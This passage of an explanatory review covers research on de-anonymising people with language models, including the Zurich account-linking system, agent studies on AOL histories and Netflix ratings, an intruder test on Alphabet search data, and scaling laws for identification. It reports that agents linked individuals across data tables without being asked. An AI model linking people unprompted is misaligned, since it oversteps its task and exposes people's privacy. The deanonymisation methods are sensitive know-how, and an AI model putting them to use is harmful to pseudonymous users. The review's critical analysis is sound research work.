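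The main test matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers found 987 people whose Hacker News page linked to their LinkedIn profile. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then searched for each person among about 89,000 active accounts. All 987 people had an account in that pool, so this was a closed-set test.

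The researchers measured recall at a given precision. They used the known answers to find a threshold at which 90% or 99% of the links were correct, then calculated the share of the true matches that the system had found. They compared the full system with a version that used only profile similarity, and with the 2008 Netflix method adapted to jobs, cities and skills.

| Precision | Recall, adapted Netflix method | Recall, profile similarity only | Recall, full system |
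|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 54.2% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 16.1% | 50.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 45.1% |

At 45.1% recall and 99% precision, the 987 searches produced 445 correct links and four false ones. The searches covered about 88 million pairs, so the false positive rate was about 1 in 22 million. A link at this threshold had a likelihood ratio of roughly 10 million.

Because there were only four errors, the result is sensitive to small changes. If the system had scored one more wrong link slightly higher, the researchers would have needed a stricter threshold, and recall could have been noticeably lower. In their comparison of different pool sizes, recall was 33.0%, not 45.1%, at the same precision and with about 89,000 candidates.

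Recall at 90% precision is a steadier measure because it is based on about 60 errors. It fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, about seven percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool. The face searches showed the same slow decline, and the researchers extrapolate this trend to pools of many millions.

### How much people reveal

A test on Reddit, a site divided into thousands of discussion communities, gave much lower figures. It covered 9,781 people who had posted in both the largest film community and at least one of five smaller ones during 2024. The researchers treated each person's posts in the large community as one account and their posts in the smaller ones as another. The system could use only which films people had discussed, when they discussed them and what they thought of them. As in the previous test, every account had a match.

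Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99% precision. It was lower than on Hacker News because the accounts contained much less evidence, not because of the size of the candidate pool, which was only about a ninth as large. Nearly half the people had discussed just one film in both places, and the system found 3.1% of them at 90% precision. It found 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more, but there were only 241 such people.

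The researchers also excluded anyone whose two accounts had no film in common, since nobody could match those people from films alone. Recall among everyone who posted in both places would therefore have been even lower.

A third test used people who had written far more, each with at least 200 Reddit comments over at least three years. The researchers split each person's comments into an earlier and a later account, a year apart, and searched for matches to 5,000 of the earlier accounts among 10,000 later ones. The best version of the system had a recall of 67.3% at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99% precision.

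That version ranked its proposed links by having a language model repeatedly compare two of them and judge which was more plausible. This needs a large batch of searches, so it can help with user discovery but not with tracking a single target. It made discovery worse in the film test, where ranking the links with a smaller model reduced recall at 90% precision from 8.7% to 3.6%.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, also used a tournament, but between candidate texts. Their language model repeatedly picked the text most likely to be by the target author from a small group, until a short ranked list remained. On anonymised reviews, it found texts by the same author in pools of tens of thousands with accuracy well above chance. However, such a ranking always has a first-placed text, even if the target author wrote none of the candidates.

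### Searches that have no match

For the third test, the Zurich team also ran searches for 5,000 people who had no account in the pool. This let them estimate how precision changes when many searches have no right answer. They write π for the share of searches that have a right answer.

A false link can arise in two ways. A *wrong pick* is a link to the wrong account when the right one is in the pool. A *false alarm* is any link at all for someone who is not in the pool. Let r be the recall, w the share of people in the pool for whom the system makes a wrong pick, and a the share of absent people for whom it raises a false alarm. The researchers' formula is then

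precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)a)

The rates r, w and a don't change with π, because r and w depend only on people who are present and a depends only on people who are absent. As matches become rarer, true links and wrong picks fall in proportion to π, while false alarms become slightly more common. If r is 50%, w is 5% and a is 1%, precision is 91% when everyone has a match, 89% when half do, and 32% when one person in a hundred does.

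The share π is a share of searches, whereas the prevalence in earlier sections is a share of compared pairs. With N candidates per search, only π/N of the compared pairs are matches. The false alarm rate is also per search, so it already includes the thousands of comparisons in each search and would probably rise in a larger pool.

The researchers use this formula in their strongest reply to the base-rate objection. They calculate that if only one search in 10,000 has a match, the system still has at least 9% recall at 90% precision. They conjecture that even where almost nobody can be identified, the system is reasonably likely to find the few people who can. If so, an observer could search for huge numbers of people, most of whom have no match, and still trust the links.

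### What 5,000 searches can establish

The calculation requires a false alarm rate of at most about 1 in a million. In a million searches at that π, 100 have a match, and at 9% recall the system finds nine of them. For 90% of its links to be true, it can make only one false link. Even if it never makes a wrong pick, it can raise only one false alarm in the 999,900 searches that have no match.

A test with 5,000 absent people cannot measure such a rate. If one of them had produced a false alarm, the estimated rate would have been 1 in 5,000, or 200 false alarms in a million searches. Precision would then have been only 33%, even if the system had found all 100 matches. The published result is therefore possible only if none of the 5,000 produced a link at the chosen threshold.

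When the estimated false alarm rate is zero, π cancels out of the formula and precision is r / (r + w), however rare matches are. This explains why recall in the researchers' graph stops falling at about 9%, which is the recall at the lowest threshold that rejects every absent person in the test.

But zero errors in 5,000 searches are compatible with a true error rate as high as 6 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, a million searches would produce about 600 false alarms alongside the nine true links, and precision would be 1.5%.

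A more typical rate would be about 1 in 5,000. The highest recall comes from placing the threshold just above the best score of any absent person in the test. If the test includes 5,000 absent people, the next one has a 1 in 5,001 chance of scoring higher than all of them. The table applies both rates to a recall of 9%, assuming no wrong picks. The researchers did not make these calculations.

| Share of searches with a match | Precision, false alarm rate 1 in 5,000 | Precision, false alarm rate 6 in 10,000 |
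|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 98% | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3% | 1.5% |

The test supports using the system where matches are fairly common. Even at the higher false alarm rate, precision stays above 90% as long as at least one search in 17 has a match. That might well be true when looking for the new accounts of people who recently left a forum, but it would not be when looking for random Reddit users on a small forum.

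Precision in the bottom row could be 1.5% or 90%, and the test cannot distinguish between them, so the row does not show that the claim is false. To establish a false alarm rate below 1 in a million, the researchers would need about three million searches for absent people without an error. They acknowledge that their estimates vary widely when π is small. They made this calculation only for versions without the tournament, because the tournament makes each search's result depend on the others.

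### Whether the error rates apply to real accounts

The researchers accept that their tests may overstate success against real pseudonymous users. People who publicly connect their accounts may reveal more about themselves than people who want to stay hidden, even after names and links are removed. A person's behavior may also differ more between platforms than between two halves of one Reddit history. But the researchers argue that the system works in several different tests, and that a low false positive rate makes any link it returns likely to be correct, "independent of the setting".

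This is somewhat plausible, because an account that reveals little gives the system little evidence for any candidate, so the system should usually return no link. Users' caution would then lower recall without producing more false links. But even if the false positive rate were the same everywhere, precision could still vary, because it also depends on π.

The rate itself could also change. A score threshold that gives 99% precision on Hacker News may give a different precision on a forum for nurses. The researchers used known answers to set thresholds separately for each test. Someone searching for real pseudonymous users would need a set of similar accounts with known owners to do the same.

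Real searches may also involve more look-alikes. The absent people in the Reddit test were ordinary active users with no special connection to the candidates. A company looking for the employee behind an anonymous account would search among people who share an employer, a city and often a profession. If one absent person in 1,000 has a look-alike in the pool, and the system wrongly links a fifth of these people, those errors alone give a false alarm rate of 1 in 5,000. A test with 5,000 absent people would still have a 37% chance of showing no such errors.

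Two small experiments show how hard it is to tell whether precision carries over. In the first, the team gave the anonymised posts of 25 Reddit users from academic communities to an agent, a language model that can search the web by itself. The agent named 13 users correctly and five wrongly, a precision of 72%. In the second, which covered 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs, it named nine correctly and one wrongly, a precision of 90%. With so few guesses, the difference could easily be chance.

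The models might also have seen some of the test accounts during training. The researchers suspect that most training data include Hacker News and Reddit, but not LinkedIn profiles. They note that the system did better when the models reasoned for longer, so memory alone cannot explain the results. Lermen expects newer models to perform better and cost less. That may well be right, but researchers would still need to test a better model on enough people who are absent from the candidate pool to measure how often it produces false matches.

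### Confirmed identities without a total

Tests on real records can avoid artificial accounts, but researchers may then not know how many people could have been identified. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They first repeated the Netflix attack with language-model agents. Each agent received a few of one person's film ratings, with some scores and dates altered, and had to find that person's record among 1,000.

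With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them were right at least 97% of the time. The researchers could calculate these rates because they had made every fragment from a record in the pool, so every search had a match.

They then used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with code numbers in place of names. They excluded histories in which people appeared to have searched for their own names, and chose 40 of the rest that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers confirmed ten of them.

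Ko and colleagues report ten confirmed links among the 40 people instead of a rate, because they can't calculate recall or precision from that count. Recall would be 25% only if all 40 people could be identified from public information, and nobody knows how many could. The count also leaves out any wrong names the agent proposed, which are needed to calculate precision. Ko and colleagues say their case studies show that such identification occurs, but not how often.

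The confirmation also has a weakness, because the researchers accepted a name if public evidence about the person fitted the search history, and the agent had used the same kind of evidence to choose the name. A different person with the same job, town and hobbies might also have fitted. As with suspects in Tor investigations, the evidence that confirms a link should be independent of the evidence that produced it. Long histories reduce this risk, and each history here contained more than 200 searches.

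The same method confirmed six identities in a set of interviews with scientists about their use of AI. Anthropic, an AI company, had published the interviews after removing names and other direct identifiers. An earlier study by Tianshi Li also confirmed six, but neither study revealed the names, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two studies found the same people. Lermen reports that the Zurich team's agent identified nine of 125 people in the dataset. Those matches were again judged by hand because there was no answer key.

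The researchers had independent confirmation in one case. They gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people they knew, and it correctly named one of those people. This shows that ordinary conversations can contain enough evidence to identify someone, but one success gives almost no information about the agent's success rate.

Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents link people without being asked. Each test used a pair of tables with ten records each and exactly one person in common. When asked only for a routine analysis of both tables, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases. In ordinary work, many pairs of tables will have nobody in common, and this test does not measure how often an agent would then link records of two different people.

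### An intruder test that counted its failures

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. Alphabet removes user identifiers and exact times, filters out queries containing uncommon names and terms, and splits each person's history into fragments of at most three related queries. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) tested these protections by trying to find named people in six months of data from six countries.

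Six people worked on the test for three weeks in October and November 2026. They built profiles of 98,501 people, mostly speakers and other event participants, from public information, and used language models to look for search fragments that fitted the profiles. They proposed links for 1,972 people. Alphabet then compared the proposed names with those on the accounts that had made the searches.

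At least one fragment was correct for 93 people, and the links for 1,118 were wrong. The links for the other 761 remained unclear, often because the searcher had not signed in to an account. Precision is 5.7% if the 352 people for whom Alphabet could not judge any fragment are left out, and would be 4.7% if all the unclear links were wrong.

| Procedure | Targets | Targets correctly linked | Precision | Share of targets correctly linked |
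|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a final human check | 35,516 | 16 | 11.3% | 0.045% |
| Without a final human check | 62,985 | 77 | 5.2% | 0.122% |
| All | 98,501 | 93 | 5.7% | 0.094% |

The two procedures had different targets, so the human check may not be the only reason their precision differed. Even so, people had reviewed and accepted the links in the first row, and nearly nine in ten of those that Alphabet could judge were wrong. This is a reason for caution about the identities that other studies confirmed by hand, although a fragment of three queries offers far less evidence than an AOL history of more than 200.

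A precision of 5.7% is low but far better than chance. Alphabet released data only for groups of at least 1,000 signed-in users with the same region, language, type of device and day, so picking a fragment at random from the right group would be right less than 0.1% of the time on average. The models found real evidence, but it was too weak given the number of other people in each group.

The intruders in this test wrongly linked at least 1,118 of their 98,501 targets, a false link rate of at least 1.1% for real people. The Zurich system, at its strictest threshold, linked none of 5,000 absent people. The two results are not directly comparable because the Zurich system had hundreds of comments per person and a threshold set using known answers. Still, the contrast shows that a low error rate on one kind of record may not hold for another.

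D'Entremont and colleagues could count both successes and failures, which was not possible in the AOL study. They still could not measure recall, because nobody knows how many of the targets had a recognisable fragment in the data. The 0.094% is the share of all targets they identified. It applies to targets with detailed public profiles, when the person trying to identify them is an outsider using only public information. A friend, or a search company with its own records, might identify more.

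Alphabet funded the study and checked the links, but did not help choose the methods or analyse the results. The researchers concluded that the risk of identification was insignificant because 0.094% was below the 0.47% limit they had set in advance. That limit assumed contracts, audits and other controls on the companies receiving the data. It also covered only correct identifications, not the harm to the 1,118 people whose names the intruders had attached to a stranger's searches.

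Each correct identification took about three hours of work and cost an estimated €105, excluding the time Alphabet spent checking the links. A real intruder would not have access to Alphabet's account names and would be left with about 17 proposed links for each correct one, without knowing which was correct.

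## Forecasting identification in large populations from small tests

Researchers usually test linkage on a few thousand people, but most worries about it concern whole countries or all the users of a large website. The Zurich team tested its language-model system on pools of up to 89,000 accounts and projected the results to 100 million. Such a forecast needs a rule for how success declines as the pool grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) proposes one and tests it on data ranging from census records to photographs of faces.

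### Correctness

The rule forecasts *correctness*, κ(n), the share of people an observer identifies correctly in a pool of n when everyone being sought is in the pool. In the simplest case, *exact matching*, the observer knows a description of the target, such as a birth date and postcode, and the same description appears in the target's record. If several people share that description, the observer has to guess among them.

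Suppose a pool holds ten people. Four share one description, three share another, and the remaining three each have their own. The observer has a 1 in 4 chance of identifying each of the first four people and a 1 in 3 chance for each of the next three, and is certain to identify the last three. That adds up to 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 correct identifications on average, so correctness, κ, is 50%. Each group contributes one correct identification, whatever its size, so κ is the number of different descriptions divided by the number of people.

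If a share sᵢ of the population has description i, that description appears among n random people with probability 1 − (1 − sᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of different descriptions, so

κ(n) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − sᵢ)ⁿ]

Each new person adds one to the denominator but adds to the sum only if their description is new. How fast κ falls as the population grows depends on how many rare descriptions have not yet appeared.

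### Entropy and tail complexity

Privacy researchers have often summarised a description by its *entropy*, the average amount of information it contains, measured in bits. A description with 2ʰ equally common values has an entropy of h bits. According to a popular rule of thumb, 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Even if all those values were equally common, some people would share one by chance, so the formula gives a correctness of only 67% among 7.53 billion people.

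Real values are far from equally common, and two descriptions with the same entropy can behave very differently. For example, suppose browser fingerprint A has 1,024 equally common values. With fingerprint B, also invented, half of all browsers share one value and the other half are spread evenly over 262,144 rare ones. Both fingerprints have 10 bits of entropy.

| People in the pool | Correctness with A | Correctness with B |
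|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 22% |

A test on 100 people would make A look much better, but B is far more dangerous in a large population. Rocher and colleagues therefore add a second parameter, *tail complexity*, which measures how much of the variety lies in rare values. It is −1 when a fixed number of values are equally common, 0 when their frequencies fall off geometrically, and 1 when there is a long tail of rare values. For a description with 40 bits of entropy, their model predicts 99% correctness among the world's population at a tail complexity of 0, but 45% at 1.

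To turn the two parameters into a full set of frequencies, the model uses a *Pitman–Yor process*. One can picture it as breaking a stick. The first piece broken off is the share of people with the first description, a piece of what remains is the share with the second, and so on without end. A parameter α controls how large the pieces tend to be, and a parameter d controls the tail. If d is 0, each break takes the same fraction of the remainder on average. If d is larger, later breaks take smaller and smaller fractions, which leaves many rare descriptions. Averaging over all the ways the stick could break gives

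κ(n) = (1/(nd)) × [Γ(1 + α) Γ(n + d + α) / (Γ(d + α) Γ(n + α)) − α]

where Γ is the factorial function extended to fractions. Together, α and d determine the entropy and the tail complexity. When d is above 0 and the pool is large, κ falls by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in n. If d is 0.5, for example, it falls to about a third.

### Fitting the curve

An analyst who has only published results can fit this curve to correctness measured at two or more small pool sizes. The method finds the entropy and tail complexity that bring the curve closest to the measurements, with more weight on larger pools. In the researchers' example, a technique identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000, and the fitted curve forecasts about 21% among 10,000. A straight line on a logarithmic scale would forecast 61%, a further drop of 19 points.

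A population divided evenly among about 2,150 descriptions gives nearly the same figures, with 98%, 80% and 21%. (The first figure is slightly off because, under exact matching, the error rate can rise at most about tenfold when the pool grows tenfold. A true 1% error among 100 people could not become 20% among 1,000.) Other populations with 80% correctness among 1,000 people lead to quite different forecasts, as these calculations from the model show:

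| Frequencies of descriptions | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 97.7% | 80% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Geometric tail (d = 0) | 97.4% | 80% | 34% | 1.2% |
| Long tail (d = 0.5) | 97.1% | 80% | 43% | 5.5% |

The three curves differ by 0.6 percentage points at 100 people and by 22 at 10,000. A forecast from two measurements can therefore depend on differences too small for the test to detect.

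### How accurate the forecasts were

Rocher and colleagues tested the law on 476 curves of correctness against pool size. Exact matching produced 400 of them, from census records, surveys, browser fingerprints and, in 150 cases, artificial data. Another 18 came from *sparse matching*, in which the observer knows a few items from a long record, such as two of the apps on someone's phone. The other 58 came from published experiments with learned models that compare faces, movements, contacts or writing.

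For each curve, they fitted the law to the small pools and compared its forecast with the measured result in the full one. They left out curves on which the technique was almost always right or almost always wrong in the small pools. Rocher and colleagues report these typical errors, in percentage points:

| Type of matching | Pool 10 times larger | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
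| Exact | 5.1 | 12.2 | 29.0 |
| Sparse | 3.6 | 10.4 | 32.6 |
| Learned models | 10.2 | 18.3 | 23.4 |

The paper's headline error of 5.1 points is for exact matching. The error for learned models is twice as large, as expected, because the derivation assumes that each person has one fixed description. Two photographs of the same face are never identical, so the derivation doesn't justify applying the law to learned models, even though it fits them well.

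How far the forecast extends matters even more. At ten times the size of the tested pool, the law clearly beat alternatives such as an exponential curve, which missed by 12 to 18 points. At 1,000 times, the law missed by 23 to 33 points, not much better than the 29 to 35 points from picking a random number between zero and the last measured value.

### Which techniques held up

Among 100 people, Google's FaceNet face recognition system performed about as well as two other learned techniques, one that recognised phones by their contacts and one that recognised authors by their writing, but the forecasts for larger populations differed. The contact and writing techniques had low tail complexities, of 0.43 and 0.33, and their correctness dropped quickly in pools of more than 100 to 1,000 people. FaceNet had a tail complexity of 1.0, and its forecast accuracy under the law was 62% for identifying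 a person from one photograph among the faces of all 7.53 billion people in the world.

FaceNet's test pool had a million faces, so that forecast is for a population about 7,500 times larger than the one tested. On the face recognition curves, the law's typical error was already 21 points when it forecast to 1,000 times the tested size. There is good evidence that accuracy declines slowly, but not enough to support the specific figure of 62%.

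The law also forecast 75% correctness for simple browser fingerprints among 4 billion devices, based on 5.5 million recorded fingerprints. This forecast has firmer support, since the error on browser data was only 12 percentage points even when extrapolating to a population 1,000 times larger. But exact matching assumes that fingerprints never change, so the forecast applies to recognising a browser before its next update.

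A forecast for one technique also does not carry over to every other technique that uses the same kind of data. The writing test used neural networks that predate the current language models to compare the style of 500 authors. The Zurich system uses what people say about themselves, and it still found more than half of its targets among 89,000 accounts.

Some people can still be identified even when average correctness is low. With fingerprint B, correctness falls from 50% among 10,000 people to 22% among a million, but the number of people with a unique fingerprint rises from about 4,900 to 74,000. Rocher and colleagues show that this number keeps growing with the population whenever the tail complexity is above 0.

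### Why a straight line often fits, and where it fails

Before this law, forecasters commonly drew a straight line through success rates plotted against the logarithm of pool size. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* found such a line in artificial data, where the share of people ranked first fell from 58% in a pool of 1,000 to below 15% in a pool of 64,000. A straight line can only describe the middle of the curve, because extending this one would give a success rate of zero at roughly 270,000 people and above 100% for pools smaller than about 17.

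Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Web Scale on a Budget*, explain why that middle can be long. They studied searches for images of a particular object among up to 100 million unrelated ones. Each search has a *hardness* x, the share of unrelated images that score higher than the right one. As with the phones and transit cards in Singapore, the right image ranks first among N unrelated ones with probability (1 − x)ᴺ. This probability stays close to 1 while N is well below 1/x and falls toward 0 soon after N passes 1/x, so searches of different hardness start to fail at different values of N.

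If as many searches first fail between 1,000 and 10,000 images as between 10,000 and 100,000, and so on, the average success rate falls by the same amount with each tenfold increase, forming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Meivar and Avidan found a spread of failure points close to this in their data, up to 100 million images. Other images may have a different spread, and the line bends wherever the spread changes. If all searches fail at similar sizes, the success rate drops steeply around those sizes.

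Their study also shows why small tests tend to overestimate success. Suppose a search has a hardness of 1 in 10 million. In a sample of 5 million images, there is a 61% chance that nothing outranks the right one, so the search will probably succeed. Among 100 million, the right image has almost no chance of ranking first. When Meivar and Avidan forecast from a 5% sample by counting the higher-scoring images, the result was too high by 0.037 to 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1. Modelling the highest scores in the sample with extreme value theory cut the average error to at most 0.008. This method requires the individual scores, which published success rates do not include.

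### The projection to 100 million accounts

The Zurich team used a straight line. For the test that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, Lermen gives the fitted line as

recall at 90% precision = 98.35% − 8.88% × log₁₀(N)

The forecast is based on six pools of 10 to 89,000 candidates and is within 3.5 percentage points of the measured recall in each. Projected recall is 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million. Leaving out the smallest pool would raise the projection for 100 million only to 28%.

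A good fit inside the tested range is weak evidence that a method will predict accurately far outside it. Rocher and colleagues name log-linear fits among the methods that lead to large over- or underestimates. The version they tested had an extra squared term, which lets the line bend. At ten times the size of the tested pool, its average error for learned models was 26 points, compared with 10 for their own law. For faces alone, the errors were close, at 11.5 points for the fit and 10.8 for the law.

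The Zurich line could be too low or too high. Between 10,000 and 89,000 candidates, recall fell from 63.2% to 55.2%. If it kept falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in candidates, as correctness does in the law when the tail is long, it would be about 48% among a million and 36% among 100 million, both higher than the line predicts. But recall could also fall faster than the line. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the top candidate was right 97% of the time among 100 people and 78% among 10,000. A straight line through those points gives 59% among a million, but the true figure is 42%.

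The projection to a million is fairly credible because it goes only 11 times beyond the largest pool tested. The projection to 100 million goes more than 1,100 times beyond it, and the fitted law was also unreliable at that distance. The team used the same approach to project 35% recall among a million candidates in its test on split Reddit histories, and described that extrapolation as coarse, with large margins of error.

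Putting the Zurich figures into the formula for κ doesn't settle the matter, because the formula is for correctness and the Zurich figures are recall at 90% precision. Correctness assumes that the observer names someone for every target, while the Zurich system returns a link only above a threshold, which the researchers reset for each pool size. As the pool grows, both measures fall because more wrong candidates outrank the right one, but recall also falls because the threshold has to rise to keep precision at 90%. In the example with normal scores, going from 10,000 people to a million cuts correctness by less than half, but recall at 90% precision by two-thirds.

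### Size is not the only thing that changes

The law applies to a larger pool drawn from the same population as the small one. Rocher and colleagues point out that the populations in which organisations use these systems are more diverse, as well as larger, than test populations. A technique tested on students at one university may work better or worse on a whole country, even if the pool is the same size.

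Both forecasts also assume that the target is in the pool. If the target may be absent, the share of searches that return the right name is κ(n) multiplied by the probability that the target is in the pool, which usually rises as the pool grows. Suppose a technique has a correctness of 80% among the 1,000 residents of a village and 21% among the 10,000 residents of the district. If the target has a 5% chance of living in the village and a 50% chance of living in the district, a search of the village returns the right name 4% of the time and a search of the district 10.5% of the time. The larger search finds more targets despite its lower correctness, but nearly 90% of the names it returns are wrong.

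### A critical population size

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) starts from the opposite case, a population with no targets. A surveillance system checks everyone against a list of attributes, such as visits to certain places, and flags anyone who matches enough of them. The *critical population size* is the size at which the system would flag about one innocent person on average.

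In Pollanen's main example, there are 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person matches each with probability 0.5%. The system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. An innocent person has five matches on average, and the probability of at least 15 is 0.0226%. This is far higher than the probability of matching 15 particular attributes, which is about 3 in 10³⁵, because any 15 of the 1,000 count and there are an enormous number of ways to choose them. A city of a million innocent people would produce about 226 false alerts, and the critical size is only about 4,400.

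With an average of λ chance matches and a threshold of c times that average, the critical size grows roughly as

√λ × e^(λ(c ln c − c + 1))

This leaves out a constant factor. In the example, λ is 5 and c is 3, so the formula gives about 1,460. Pollanen puts the probability of a chance match between DNA profiles at around 1 in a trillion. The critical size is then about a trillion people, so a database of a million is far too small for chance matches to be a problem.

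Raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 cuts the false alerts in the city from 226 to 0.35, so Pollanen's conclusion that failure beyond the critical scale "cannot be prevented through threshold adjustment or algorithmic refinement" is too strong. The main analysis leaves aside the real targets, some of whom the higher threshold would miss. Suppose the city also has 100 real targets who match 25 attributes on average, with the same kind of random variation. Raising the threshold from 15 to 20 then reduces the number of targets found from 99 to 87, but increases precision from 30% to above 99%.

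The warning is more convincing for a system that keeps collecting data without changing its threshold. If the number of attributes doubles to 2,000, an innocent person has ten chance matches on average, and false alerts in the city rise from 226 to about 83,500. Raising the threshold to 24 would reduce them to about 120, but someone has to notice the problem first.

These numbers assume that an innocent person's matches are independent, but anyone who works near one flagged location probably passes several others. In Pollanen's example, a city has 10,000 map squares and the threshold is 75 matches. The critical population is about 1,560 if the squares are independent, but only about seven if places within roughly 500 metres of each other tend to match together. Pollanen describes this adjustment as a heuristic.

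The effect was much milder in census records of 30,162 people, with 15 attributes such as self-employment and long working hours. At thresholds of four to seven matches, the system flagged 1.1 to 1.6 times as many people as the independent model predicted. At eight matches, it flagged slightly fewer. Census categories overlap much less than neighbouring map squares do, and Pollanen had no data from a working surveillance system with which to tell which example is closer to practice.
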